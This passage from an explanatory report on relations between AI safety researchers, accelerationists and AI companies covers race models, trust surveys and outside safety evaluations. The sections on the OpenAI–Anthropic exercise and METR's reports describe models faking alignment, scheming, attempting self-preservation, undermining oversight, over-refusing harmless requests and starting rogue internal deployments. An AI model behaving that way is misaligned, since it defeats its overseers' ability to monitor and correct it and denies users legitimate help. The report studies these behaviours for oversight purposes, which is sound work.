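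By the study's measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised this to 90.7%, so a few people provide much of the contact between the fields. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them. Randomly shuffling the labels or rearranging the links produced less separation, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

None of this shows that the groups dislike each other. People usually write papers with their supervisors, students and colleagues, and with others who know the same methods. Someone who studies the inner workings of a language model may have no reason to write with someone who interviews people about unfair welfare decisions, even if they are good friends. Funding and conference deadlines also affect who works together. The classification is also rough, because many people don't belong wholly to either field.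 Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both.

Separation could still lead to hostility. Bristow and colleagues warn that groups with different norms and little contact may talk past each other, which increases the risk of animosity. Co-authorship data alone can't test this because they don't measure what researchers think of one another.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,536 AI safety and AI ethics papers on how directly each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. They classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Only 32 papers, fewer than 1%, counted as "radical confrontation", in which one side tries to discredit the other. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to fall into this group.

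The study defines disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but its scoring gives the lowest mark to any paper that never mentions the other field, even though a paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to mention it. Journals and conferences also discourage insults, so published papers probably contain less hostility than people express online. Even so, open hostility seems rare in published papers, where researchers do most of their formal arguing.

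### What reduces hostility

Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when the groups have equal status, work towards a common goal and have the support of the authorities. Psychologists call this the contact hypothesis. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp tested it in a 2006 meta-analysis of more than 500 studies. People with more contact were usually less prejudiced, but the average correlation was modest, at about −0.2. Allport's conditions made contact more effective but were not essential. Most of the studies concerned ethnic and similar groups, not professional or ideological rivals.

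Safety researchers who work at AI companies already have a lot of contact with the people who build the models. This seems to prevent personal dislike better than it prevents disagreement. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google over the pace of AI, but said that he loved his colleagues. The contact isn't always on equal terms, though. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he complained that safety had lost out to products. Daily work with engineers also doesn't put safety researchers in contact with the investors and political staff who attack them.

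People may also avoid contact with their opponents. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) asked 608 Americans to choose repeatedly between discussing immigration with a political opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death. The researchers varied the time spent thinking about death to measure how much unpleasantness people would endure to avoid the conversation. Participants were much less averse to the conversation when the opponent was an AI trained to represent a typical member of the other party. Talking to an AI trained to represent accelerationists could be an easier first step towards talking to real ones, but it would help only if the AI represented their views fairly.

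Correcting false beliefs is easier. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* describes a survey in which people guessed that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure was 2.2%. Correcting such mistakes reduced hostility. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) found in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence* that people overestimated their opponents' support for violence, and that correcting this reduced their own support for it. After the attack on Altman's home, an accurate survey of safety campaigners' views on violence might therefore be useful, provided that the results are as reassuring as most campaigners would expect.

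In an experiment with 331 Democrats and Republicans, Waytz and colleagues offered some participants money for accurate answers. Those without the offer rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love for its own members at 3.89. Those with the offer rated hatred at 4.35 and love at 4.70, and were slightly more optimistic about resolving the conflict. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But if the change was real, people can judge their opponents more fairly when they have a reason to, and a political committee or a popular podcast usually gives them a reason to judge less fairly.

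Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of dealing with a divide like the one between safety and ethics, each with some advantages. Radical confrontation can expose hidden assumptions and show who decides what counts as serious research, but it often turns into personal attacks. Disengagement lets people get on with their work and may protect their funding from politics, but it leaves caricatures unchallenged. "Compartmentalized coexistence" means sharing conferences and committees without discussing the disagreement. It helps groups take a common position with regulators, but problems that involve both fields can go unnoticed.

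The fourth way, "critical bridging", means mapping the disagreement openly while working together on specific shared problems, without either group having to adopt the other's values. The paper favors it for problems that both fields study, such as how to make AI systems transparent, but doesn't claim that it suits every dispute. The joint statement by the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams took this approach. Safety researchers and accelerationists could begin a similar project by testing whether a model helps attackers or defenders more, because both groups need the answer and neither has to concede anything about extinction to look for it.

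## When cooperation needs trust, and when distrust is justified

Distrust between AI companies could lead them to build AI less safely, because a company that expects its rivals to cut corners on safety has a reason to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this would happen and when more trust would make no difference.

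### A game between two developers

Suppose two companies are building similar AI systems. Each can either race or be cautious, which means working more slowly and testing more. The table shows what one company gets from each combination, in invented units. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

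A company that races while its rival is cautious wins customers but runs a greater risk of an accident, so each company prefers to be cautious if the other is. The worst result for a company is to be cautious while its rival races and takes the market.

If a company thinks its rival will be cautious with probability p, caution gives it 4p on average and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Caution is the better choice only if 4p is greater than p + 2, so p must exceed 2/3. A company that puts p at 60% expects 2.4 from caution and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If its rival reasons the same way, both get 2 when they could have had 4. This can happen even if neither dislikes the other, and each can afterwards cite the other's racing as proof that it was right to be suspicious.

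Now suppose that inspectors at both companies can warn a cautious company that its rival has started to race. The warning comes in time for the cautious company to save some of its business, so being cautious alone is worth 1 instead of 0. Caution is now worth 3p + 1 on average, which is more than racing is worth once p exceeds 1/2. The company that put p at 60% will choose caution, although its opinion of its rival hasn't changed.

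Trust can't help if the payoff for racing alone is large enough. If a lone racer gets 5, racing gives 3p + 2 on average, and caution would give more only if p were greater than 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. Even a company that is certain its rival will be cautious does better by racing. The inspectors' warning doesn't change this, so the companies need some form of enforcement. For example, a fine of 2 units on every racer would cut the payoff to 3 for a lone racer and to 0 for each company if both race. Caution would then give more on average if there were any chance that the rival would be cautious.

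*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries often overestimate what they would gain by racing alone. A lead in AI might not let a country dominate the world, because rivals could attack its AI projects or threaten to. Going faster would also make the country more likely to lose control of its own systems. The argument is tentative and applies less well to companies, which can't threaten to attack each other's data centres.

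### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes ill will in a model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weaker capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

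A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader wins with safety s, the follower gets s(1 − e) on average. The follower can overtake only by reducing its own safety below s − d, which would give it slightly less than s − d. It has no reason to do this if s − d is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants the most safety it can have without losing, so it chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

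With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.3, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken. With the same lead, its safety falls to 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5, leaving a 40% chance of disaster, and to 0.3 at an enmity of 1, leaving a 70% chance. These results match Armstrong and colleagues' formula. The follower's payoffs also support the result at an enmity of 0.5. The follower gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by staying behind and just under 0.3 by overtaking, so it stays behind.

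Enmity in this model covers more than hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, describes enmity as how bad a firm considers another firm's victory compared with a disaster. A team might bear its rival no ill will but expect the rival's AI to serve a dictator or a monopoly. A sincere disagreement about who should control AI could therefore do as much damage as hatred.

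Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. In the model, it is always safest if no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, but sharing information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With two teams, and enmity and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if the teams know both capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own.

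Extra teams usually increase the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

These findings don't count against inspections, because the harmful information in the model is about capability, and inspectors could confirm that a company is taking precautions without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy about capability can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing may also encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

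Both models are about rival developers, so they apply only indirectly to safety researchers and accelerationists. An evaluator at METR isn't racing to build AI, and an accelerationist investor doesn't set a developer's level of safety. But the evaluator can check what a company is doing, the investor can fund a campaign against the law that would impose a fine, and either can persuade one company to think worse of another.

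### What makes developers more likely to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five things that make companies more likely to be cautious together. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. A company is more likely to cooperate if it:

- trusts its rival to be cautious
- expects more benefit from shared caution
- would lose less by being cautious alone
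- would gain less by racing alone
- expects a worse result if everyone races

Each item corresponds to a number in the two-company game. A company does better by being cautious only if its trust in the rival exceeds X/(X + Y), where X is how much it loses by being cautious if the rival races, and Y is how much it gains by being cautious if the rival is cautious too. In the first version of the game, X is 2 − 0 and Y is 4 − 3, so the threshold is 2/3.

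Under this formula, disagreement about the danger could reduce cooperation even without hostility. If a company decides that a race would be worth only 1 to it instead of 2, X falls to 1 and the threshold to 1/2, so the company needs less trust to cooperate. If it thinks the race would be worth 3, the threshold rises to 3/4. Two companies that trust each other equally may therefore act differently because one is less worried about accidents.

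Short timelines could also weaken cooperation, even between companies on excellent terms. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward caution and punish cheating, so they have a reason to build a good reputation early. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that companies play only once. A company that expects the decisive breakthrough next year has less reason to care about its reputation the year after.

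Askell and colleagues expect both trust and distrust to build on themselves, so they warn against needlessly hostile talk about AI development. They also recommend some forgiveness, because a company may break a rule by mistake, and a rival that retaliates at once could start a long quarrel. They suggest joint research on safety and security, more openness to oversight, and rewards or penalties that encourage caution. If the lone racer's prize is as large as 5, companies would gain little from only trying to correct each other's false beliefs, because their beliefs would then be accurate.

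They assume that being first brings a reward, though they admit it may not. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and wait until the rules are clearer. To examine a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider implausible.

### When verification can replace trust

Good monitoring makes people less vulnerable to one another, so they can cooperate with less trust. That makes it attractive to people who have been hostile to each other for years, because they don't have to repair their relationship first.

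The speed of verification is as important as its accuracy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that agree to limit their pace but can hide new systems for a time before releasing them. The longer a company can hide a system from rivals, the larger the lead it can gain by breaking the agreement, and the stronger its incentive to do so. Inspectors who see only released models may therefore discover a violation too late.

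Quick inspection could help in the two-company game even when a lone racer would get 5. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a lone racer early enough for its rival to start racing too, which leaves both companies with 2. The lone racer's average payoff falls to 3.5, and the cautious company's rises from 0 to 1. Caution is then the better choice if p exceeds 2/3, so the decision depends on trust again. If inspectors caught only one lone racer in three, racing would still do at least as well as caution, whatever the company believed. The threat of retaliation deters racing as a fine would, but only if the rival can catch up.

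Retaliation also leaves both companies racing, so penalties from outside the industry may be better. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in the nuclear and chemical industries. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One possible reason is that a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and punish companies that ignore it.

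People then have to trust the inspectors and whoever imposes the penalties. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed (the average was 54%), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Verification can still be worthwhile, because it may be easier to find one inspector whom both sides accept than to get every company to trust all the others.

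### Whom AI researchers trust

Trust is an attitude, and it helps the person or company that holds it only if the other party is trustworthy. Suppose a company in the first version of the game thinks its rival is 80% likely to be cautious when the true chance is 40%. It chooses caution and gets 1.6 on average, when racing would have given it 2.4. A friendly conference that raised the company's trust without changing its rival's conduct would have harmed the company. Too little trust can also do harm. If the true chance is 80% and the company believes it is 40%, the company races and gets 2.8 on average instead of 3.2, and a rival that was cautious gets nothing.

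Surveys can measure how much people trust an organization, but not whether it deserves that trust. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in September and October 2019. The respondents, about 17% of those contacted, had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Each rated how much they would trust five randomly chosen organizations to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

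| Organization | Average trust (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organizations | 2.12 |
| Intergovernmental research organizations, such as CERN | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| Facebook | 0.58 |

Only about 100 to 130 people rated each company, so the scores of the four from OpenAI to Google are too close to rank with confidence. Facebook's low score is a clearer result. Researchers preferred scientific bodies that had little power over AI, perhaps because those bodies had few chances to disappoint them.

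These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2019, Anthropic didn't exist, ChatGPT was three years away, and OpenAI had only that year stopped being purely a nonprofit. The respondents were also general machine learning researchers, and few specialized in safety.

A later Pew Research Center survey, published in April 2025, suggests that distrust of companies is widespread. Pew questioned 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults during 2024, eWeek reported. According to eMarketer, 55% of the experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. University experts were much more likely than industry experts to lack confidence, according to Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Industry experts may know more about the companies' precautions, or they may not want to think badly of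 their employers. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so comparing them can't show whether trust fell after 2019.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses another survey, which 4,260 AI researchers answered in the summer of 2024. When asked for their single biggest worry, 3.9% named the concentration of power in a few hands and 3% named existential risk. The share who take existential risk seriously may be higher, because someone who named misinformation might also fear extinction. Even so, safety researchers who refuse to work with companies because of these risks can't assume that most AI researchers share their reason.

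### Whether safety researchers should work with the companies

The strongest reason for safety researchers to cooperate with AI companies is access to unreleased systems. Outsiders can study a model whose weights are public, but they can examine an unreleased one only if the company lets them or the law forces it to. Even government testers mostly need the companies' consent, so for now a researcher who won't deal with the companies will miss some of the most important evidence.

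Access is of little use if companies ignore what researchers find. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI and Anthropic's dropped pause pledge are reasons to worry that they will, though Anthropic's delay of its next flagship model is encouraging. Such decisions have many causes, and it is hard to know how much researchers inside the companies influenced them. Researchers can also gain influence by leaving. Jacob Coxon's warning attracted attention partly because he had worked at two of the companies he criticized, so cooperation can make later opposition more credible.

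Cooperation is also worthwhile if it produces better safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues recommend directing research towards kinds of AI in which developers gain little by taking risks. A safeguard that doesn't slow development would help even if the companies hated each other, since none of them would gain by leaving it out. Companies have less reason to adopt safeguards that slow them down, so the argument again depends on influence or law.

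The risk of capture is one of the main reasons to refuse to cooperate. An evaluator such as METR needs the companies' permission to examine their internal systems, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. Governments may face a similar problem. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reported that the 350 experts it surveyed named regulatory capture as a top concern, because AI companies might gain power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them. Having a reason to go easy on a company is not evidence that a particular overseer has done so, but softening or omitting a finding after the company objected would be. Before starting work, evaluators can reduce the risk by securing the right to publish their findings.

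Financial ties raise a similar problem. A researcher who holds shares in an AI company stands to lose money if the company slows down, and a funder with investments in the industry may prefer research that doesn't threaten them. Someone who enjoys machine learning may also easily conclude that the world needs more of it. But people who cared only about pay or interesting engineering could often find both outside safety research. Coxon called for a pause while he still owned shares in OpenAI. A financial tie is a good reason to check someone's work, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong.

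Some people object that researchers make a dangerous company look responsible. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, divides the community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who don't want to race at all. In the discussion that followed, one reader restated the dispute as whether alignment research is still worth doing if it provides cover for racing. Another replied that most people who claim to do alignment while opposing the race are insincere and really support it, but offered little evidence for this sweeping accusation.

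The objection about cover also assumes that employing safety researchers reassures the public or officials. Pew found that most Americans have little or no confidence in the companies, which suggests that the cover isn't very effective, though confidence might be lower still without it. Officials could be easier to reassure, especially if they already want to avoid regulation.

The argument that safety work speeds up AI is harder to answer. Askell and colleagues expect customers to value safer systems more, which usually helps because it gives companies a reason to invest in safety. But a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell, and the company can spend the revenue on a more powerful model. If a release is waiting only for a safeguard, the researcher who supplies the safeguard brings the release forward. Whether this does more harm than good depends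 on how much danger the safeguard removes and how much time the world loses. Someone who expects catastrophe soon will give more weight to the lost time.

These objections apply much more to some kinds of work than to others. An outside evaluator who accepts no shares in the company and can publish without its approval gets most of the benefit of access and does little to speed up AI. Alignment research inside a company is harder to judge, because its value depends on whether the company will use the results when they are inconvenient. Pretraining is the hardest to justify as a contribution to safety, since it directly makes the next model more capable. The usual defence is that a less careful person would otherwise do it. Researchers should therefore cooperate on terms that protect their independence, and they have good reason to refuse if a company won't agree to those terms.

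### Whether accelerationists should trust safety groups

Accelerationists have their own reasons to refuse cooperation. They suspect that safety groups want control over AI, or that the rules those groups propose will protect companies that are already large.

The worry about control is reasonable when a proposal is vague. Tegmark asked people to sign a 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence, and said experts could define the terms once there was enough political will. An OpenAI employee replied that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how to separate work on it from other AI development. He also feared that a ban would drive the work into secrecy. Accelerationists who sign such a statement can't know how much power they are giving away, whatever they think of Tegmark's motives. The worry is weaker when the proposal is a narrow rule, such as a duty to publish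 test results, because the rule's limits are clear from the start.

Some critics of Big Tech share accelerationists' suspicion that regulation protects large firms. They say that leading AI companies support regulation to keep out smaller challengers, according to a press report quoted in *Experts don't trust tech CEOs on AI, survey shows*. Accelerationists also have an economic argument against agreements to slow down. Competition law exists partly because cooperation between companies can hurt their customers, as Askell and colleagues point out. An agreement to slow down could leave customers with fewer and more expensive products, much as a cartel would.

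The charge that regulation protects the leading AI companies is weaker against laws that exempt smaller companies, such as SB 53, and weaker still against a ban on superintelligence, which would restrict those leaders most. Tegmark says he offered the 2025 statement calling for such a ban to the chief executives of all the American frontier companies, and none of them signed. If they thought a ban would protect their position, we might expect at least one of them to have supported it.

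A rule can favour large companies even when everyone who proposed it is sincere. Accelerationists can therefore judge a rule without first deciding whether safety researchers are honest, by asking what it would cost a start-up, who would enforce it and how a company could appeal. They can also check a safety group's measurements if it publishes its methods, even if they think its staff want the whole industry shut down.

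## Joint safety testing

A company can usually decide which models outside testers see, which employees they meet and what they publish, so a company that distrusts the testers can limit their work at every stage. The public may also distrust the company, which is a major reason to have outsiders do the testing.

### What an outside tester needs

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic listed four requirements for anyone who evaluates its most advanced models: expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish.

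Testers need enough expertise to recognize when a test has gone wrong, for example because the model was only pretending to be aligned. If their skill is in doubt, the company will expect false alarms and its critics may not believe a clean result. Qualified people tend to have ties to the industry. Josh Engels, for instance, went to METR from Google DeepMind's safety team.

The simplest way to give testers access is through the interface customers use to send requests to a model. But filters outside the model may block dangerous requests, so testers who want to know how the model itself behaves may need some of those filters turned off. To judge how well a company manages risk, testers also need access to unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and staff, much of which would also help a competitor or a thief.

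Internal records sometimes matter more to outside reviewers than access to the model, because they can contain information that testing can't reveal. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) noted that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model had become too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. METR also expected Anthropic to make clear that one of the 16 had never directly answered a key question.

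Anthropic thinks independent evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money or operations, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens to run them. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw that help or choose another evaluator next time. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

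The company worries that testers will publish its trade secrets, and readers worry that the company will remove embarrassing findings from the published results by claiming they are trade secrets.

In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking companies for a "safe harbor" for people who test models without an invitation. They feared that a company might ban their accounts or take legal action if they tested its models too hard, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. Companies have since done more to help the testers they choose. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and it said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that testers of its o3 model had received both early versions and candidates for the final release. These arrangements don't protect people a company would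 never invite, who may be the most willing to embarrass it.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tests covered sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), whistleblowing to outsiders, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. Both companies relaxed some of the filters outside their models, so the results describe the models themselves and may not match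 what customers see in ChatGPT or the Claude app.

In the largest part of the work, one version of Claude invented situations and played the other characters in them, such as a user asking for help with a crime. Another Claude then scored the tested model's behaviour, usually without knowing which company had made it. Each average score came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, and that only clear differences between models are informative.

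They found no model that was severely misaligned, though every model behaved worryingly in some simulations. o3 often matched or outperformed Anthropic's best models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. The summary describes both o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned as Claude overall, but the main text groups o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on many measures. o3 refused harmless requests most often, scoring high for this in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

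OpenAI's findings on the Claude 4 models were also mixed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. The models were generally good at deciding which instructions should take priority and at recognizing their own uncertainty, but worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In tests for scheming, they did especially well or especially badly, depending on the test.

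Anthropic said that OpenAI's results had taught it about weaknesses in its own models, and that testing OpenAI's models had improved its tools. Anthropic also reported that OpenAI's o3 did as well as its own models. This is evidence of good faith, since a company that only wanted to damage its rival would have had little reason to publish it.

The companies also gave up fairly little by cooperating. They tested each other's publicly available models, so neither had to reveal an unreleased system. Bowman and colleagues couldn't use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro because it didn't work with their tools. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. By then, both had released newer models that they said had improved.

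Anthropic and OpenAI remained commercial rivals during the exercise. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety tests, according to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI’s access to Claude models*.

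It is unclear whether they have repeated the exercise. The more ambitious tests in 2026 relied on third parties, which don't sell competing models and so have less to gain from a company's secrets.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR obtained much deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing.

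METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that did not need their approval. Some earlier agreements had required a company's approval before METR could publish. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication and made only minor edits in response, to correct or add information.

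The report examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very hard to stop. It expected agents to become substantially more able to do so within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

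METR acknowledged the arrangement's weaknesses. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the project without METR disclosing this, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

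METR also said its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions. This was one reason it offered the silent exit and contested relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

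METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator trying to hide a bias would hardly have published this list. But METR seems to have held back some criticism before any company objected. That is a mild form of capture, and it is harder for outsiders to detect than a finding that changed after a complaint.

If companies take fewer precautions when they learn that a rival is close behind, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the lack of capability rankings may reduce risk. But without a comparison of their precautions, customers and officials can't reward the most careful company.

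### The negotiations over embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluation began on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the computers they used stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to reveal that it had done so.

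In September Dario Amodei proposed giving assessors much greater freedom, including the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, one of whom said Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October.

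Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't cover all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text.

Reuters saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what counts as confidential, it can control much of a report without asking to approve it.

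More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for broad access for evaluators, independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR also proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and disclose the limits they place on access.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and about the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

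OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the task of each. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) give the fullest account of Apollo's terms.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Publication | Redaction |
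|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | One narrow subject, currently the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | One review at a time | Only with Anthropic's approval | Covered by the approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More internal information | Not reported | No approval needed | Anthropic may redact; the evaluator may object publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (six METR staff) | Close to that of an employee, except for customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Not reported | No approval needed | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may object publicly |
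| OpenAI and Apollo Research (six staff) | Agreed models, periods and safety claims; approved employees | Four months | Two reports | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect |
| OpenAI and METR | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Findings | Confidential material |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not reported | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers | Confidential material |
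| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, to find gaps | Not reported | Findings | Confidential material |

METR's work at OpenAI concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed that METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring again.

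Goodfire's role is closer to that of a consultant, and Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to evaluate a company that might yet buy it.

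Anthropic's access tiers suggest that it trusts evaluators more as it gains experience with them. METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports before it got the deepest access, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review. This is a sensible way to work with an unfamiliar evaluator, but it also gives evaluators in the lowest tier a reason to soften their criticism, since Anthropic decides whether they get more access.

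Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel isn't perfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't send the examiner away. METR can publish a complaint, which would probably embarrass a company that had just advertised METR's independence, but it can't order Anthropic to change anything.

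### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Several researchers say the November agreements fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow assignments, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, who called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

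Apollo's terms show what the critics mean. Its researchers can speak freely only to employees on a list that OpenAI chooses, though Apollo can suggest names. If anybody else approaches them, they have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

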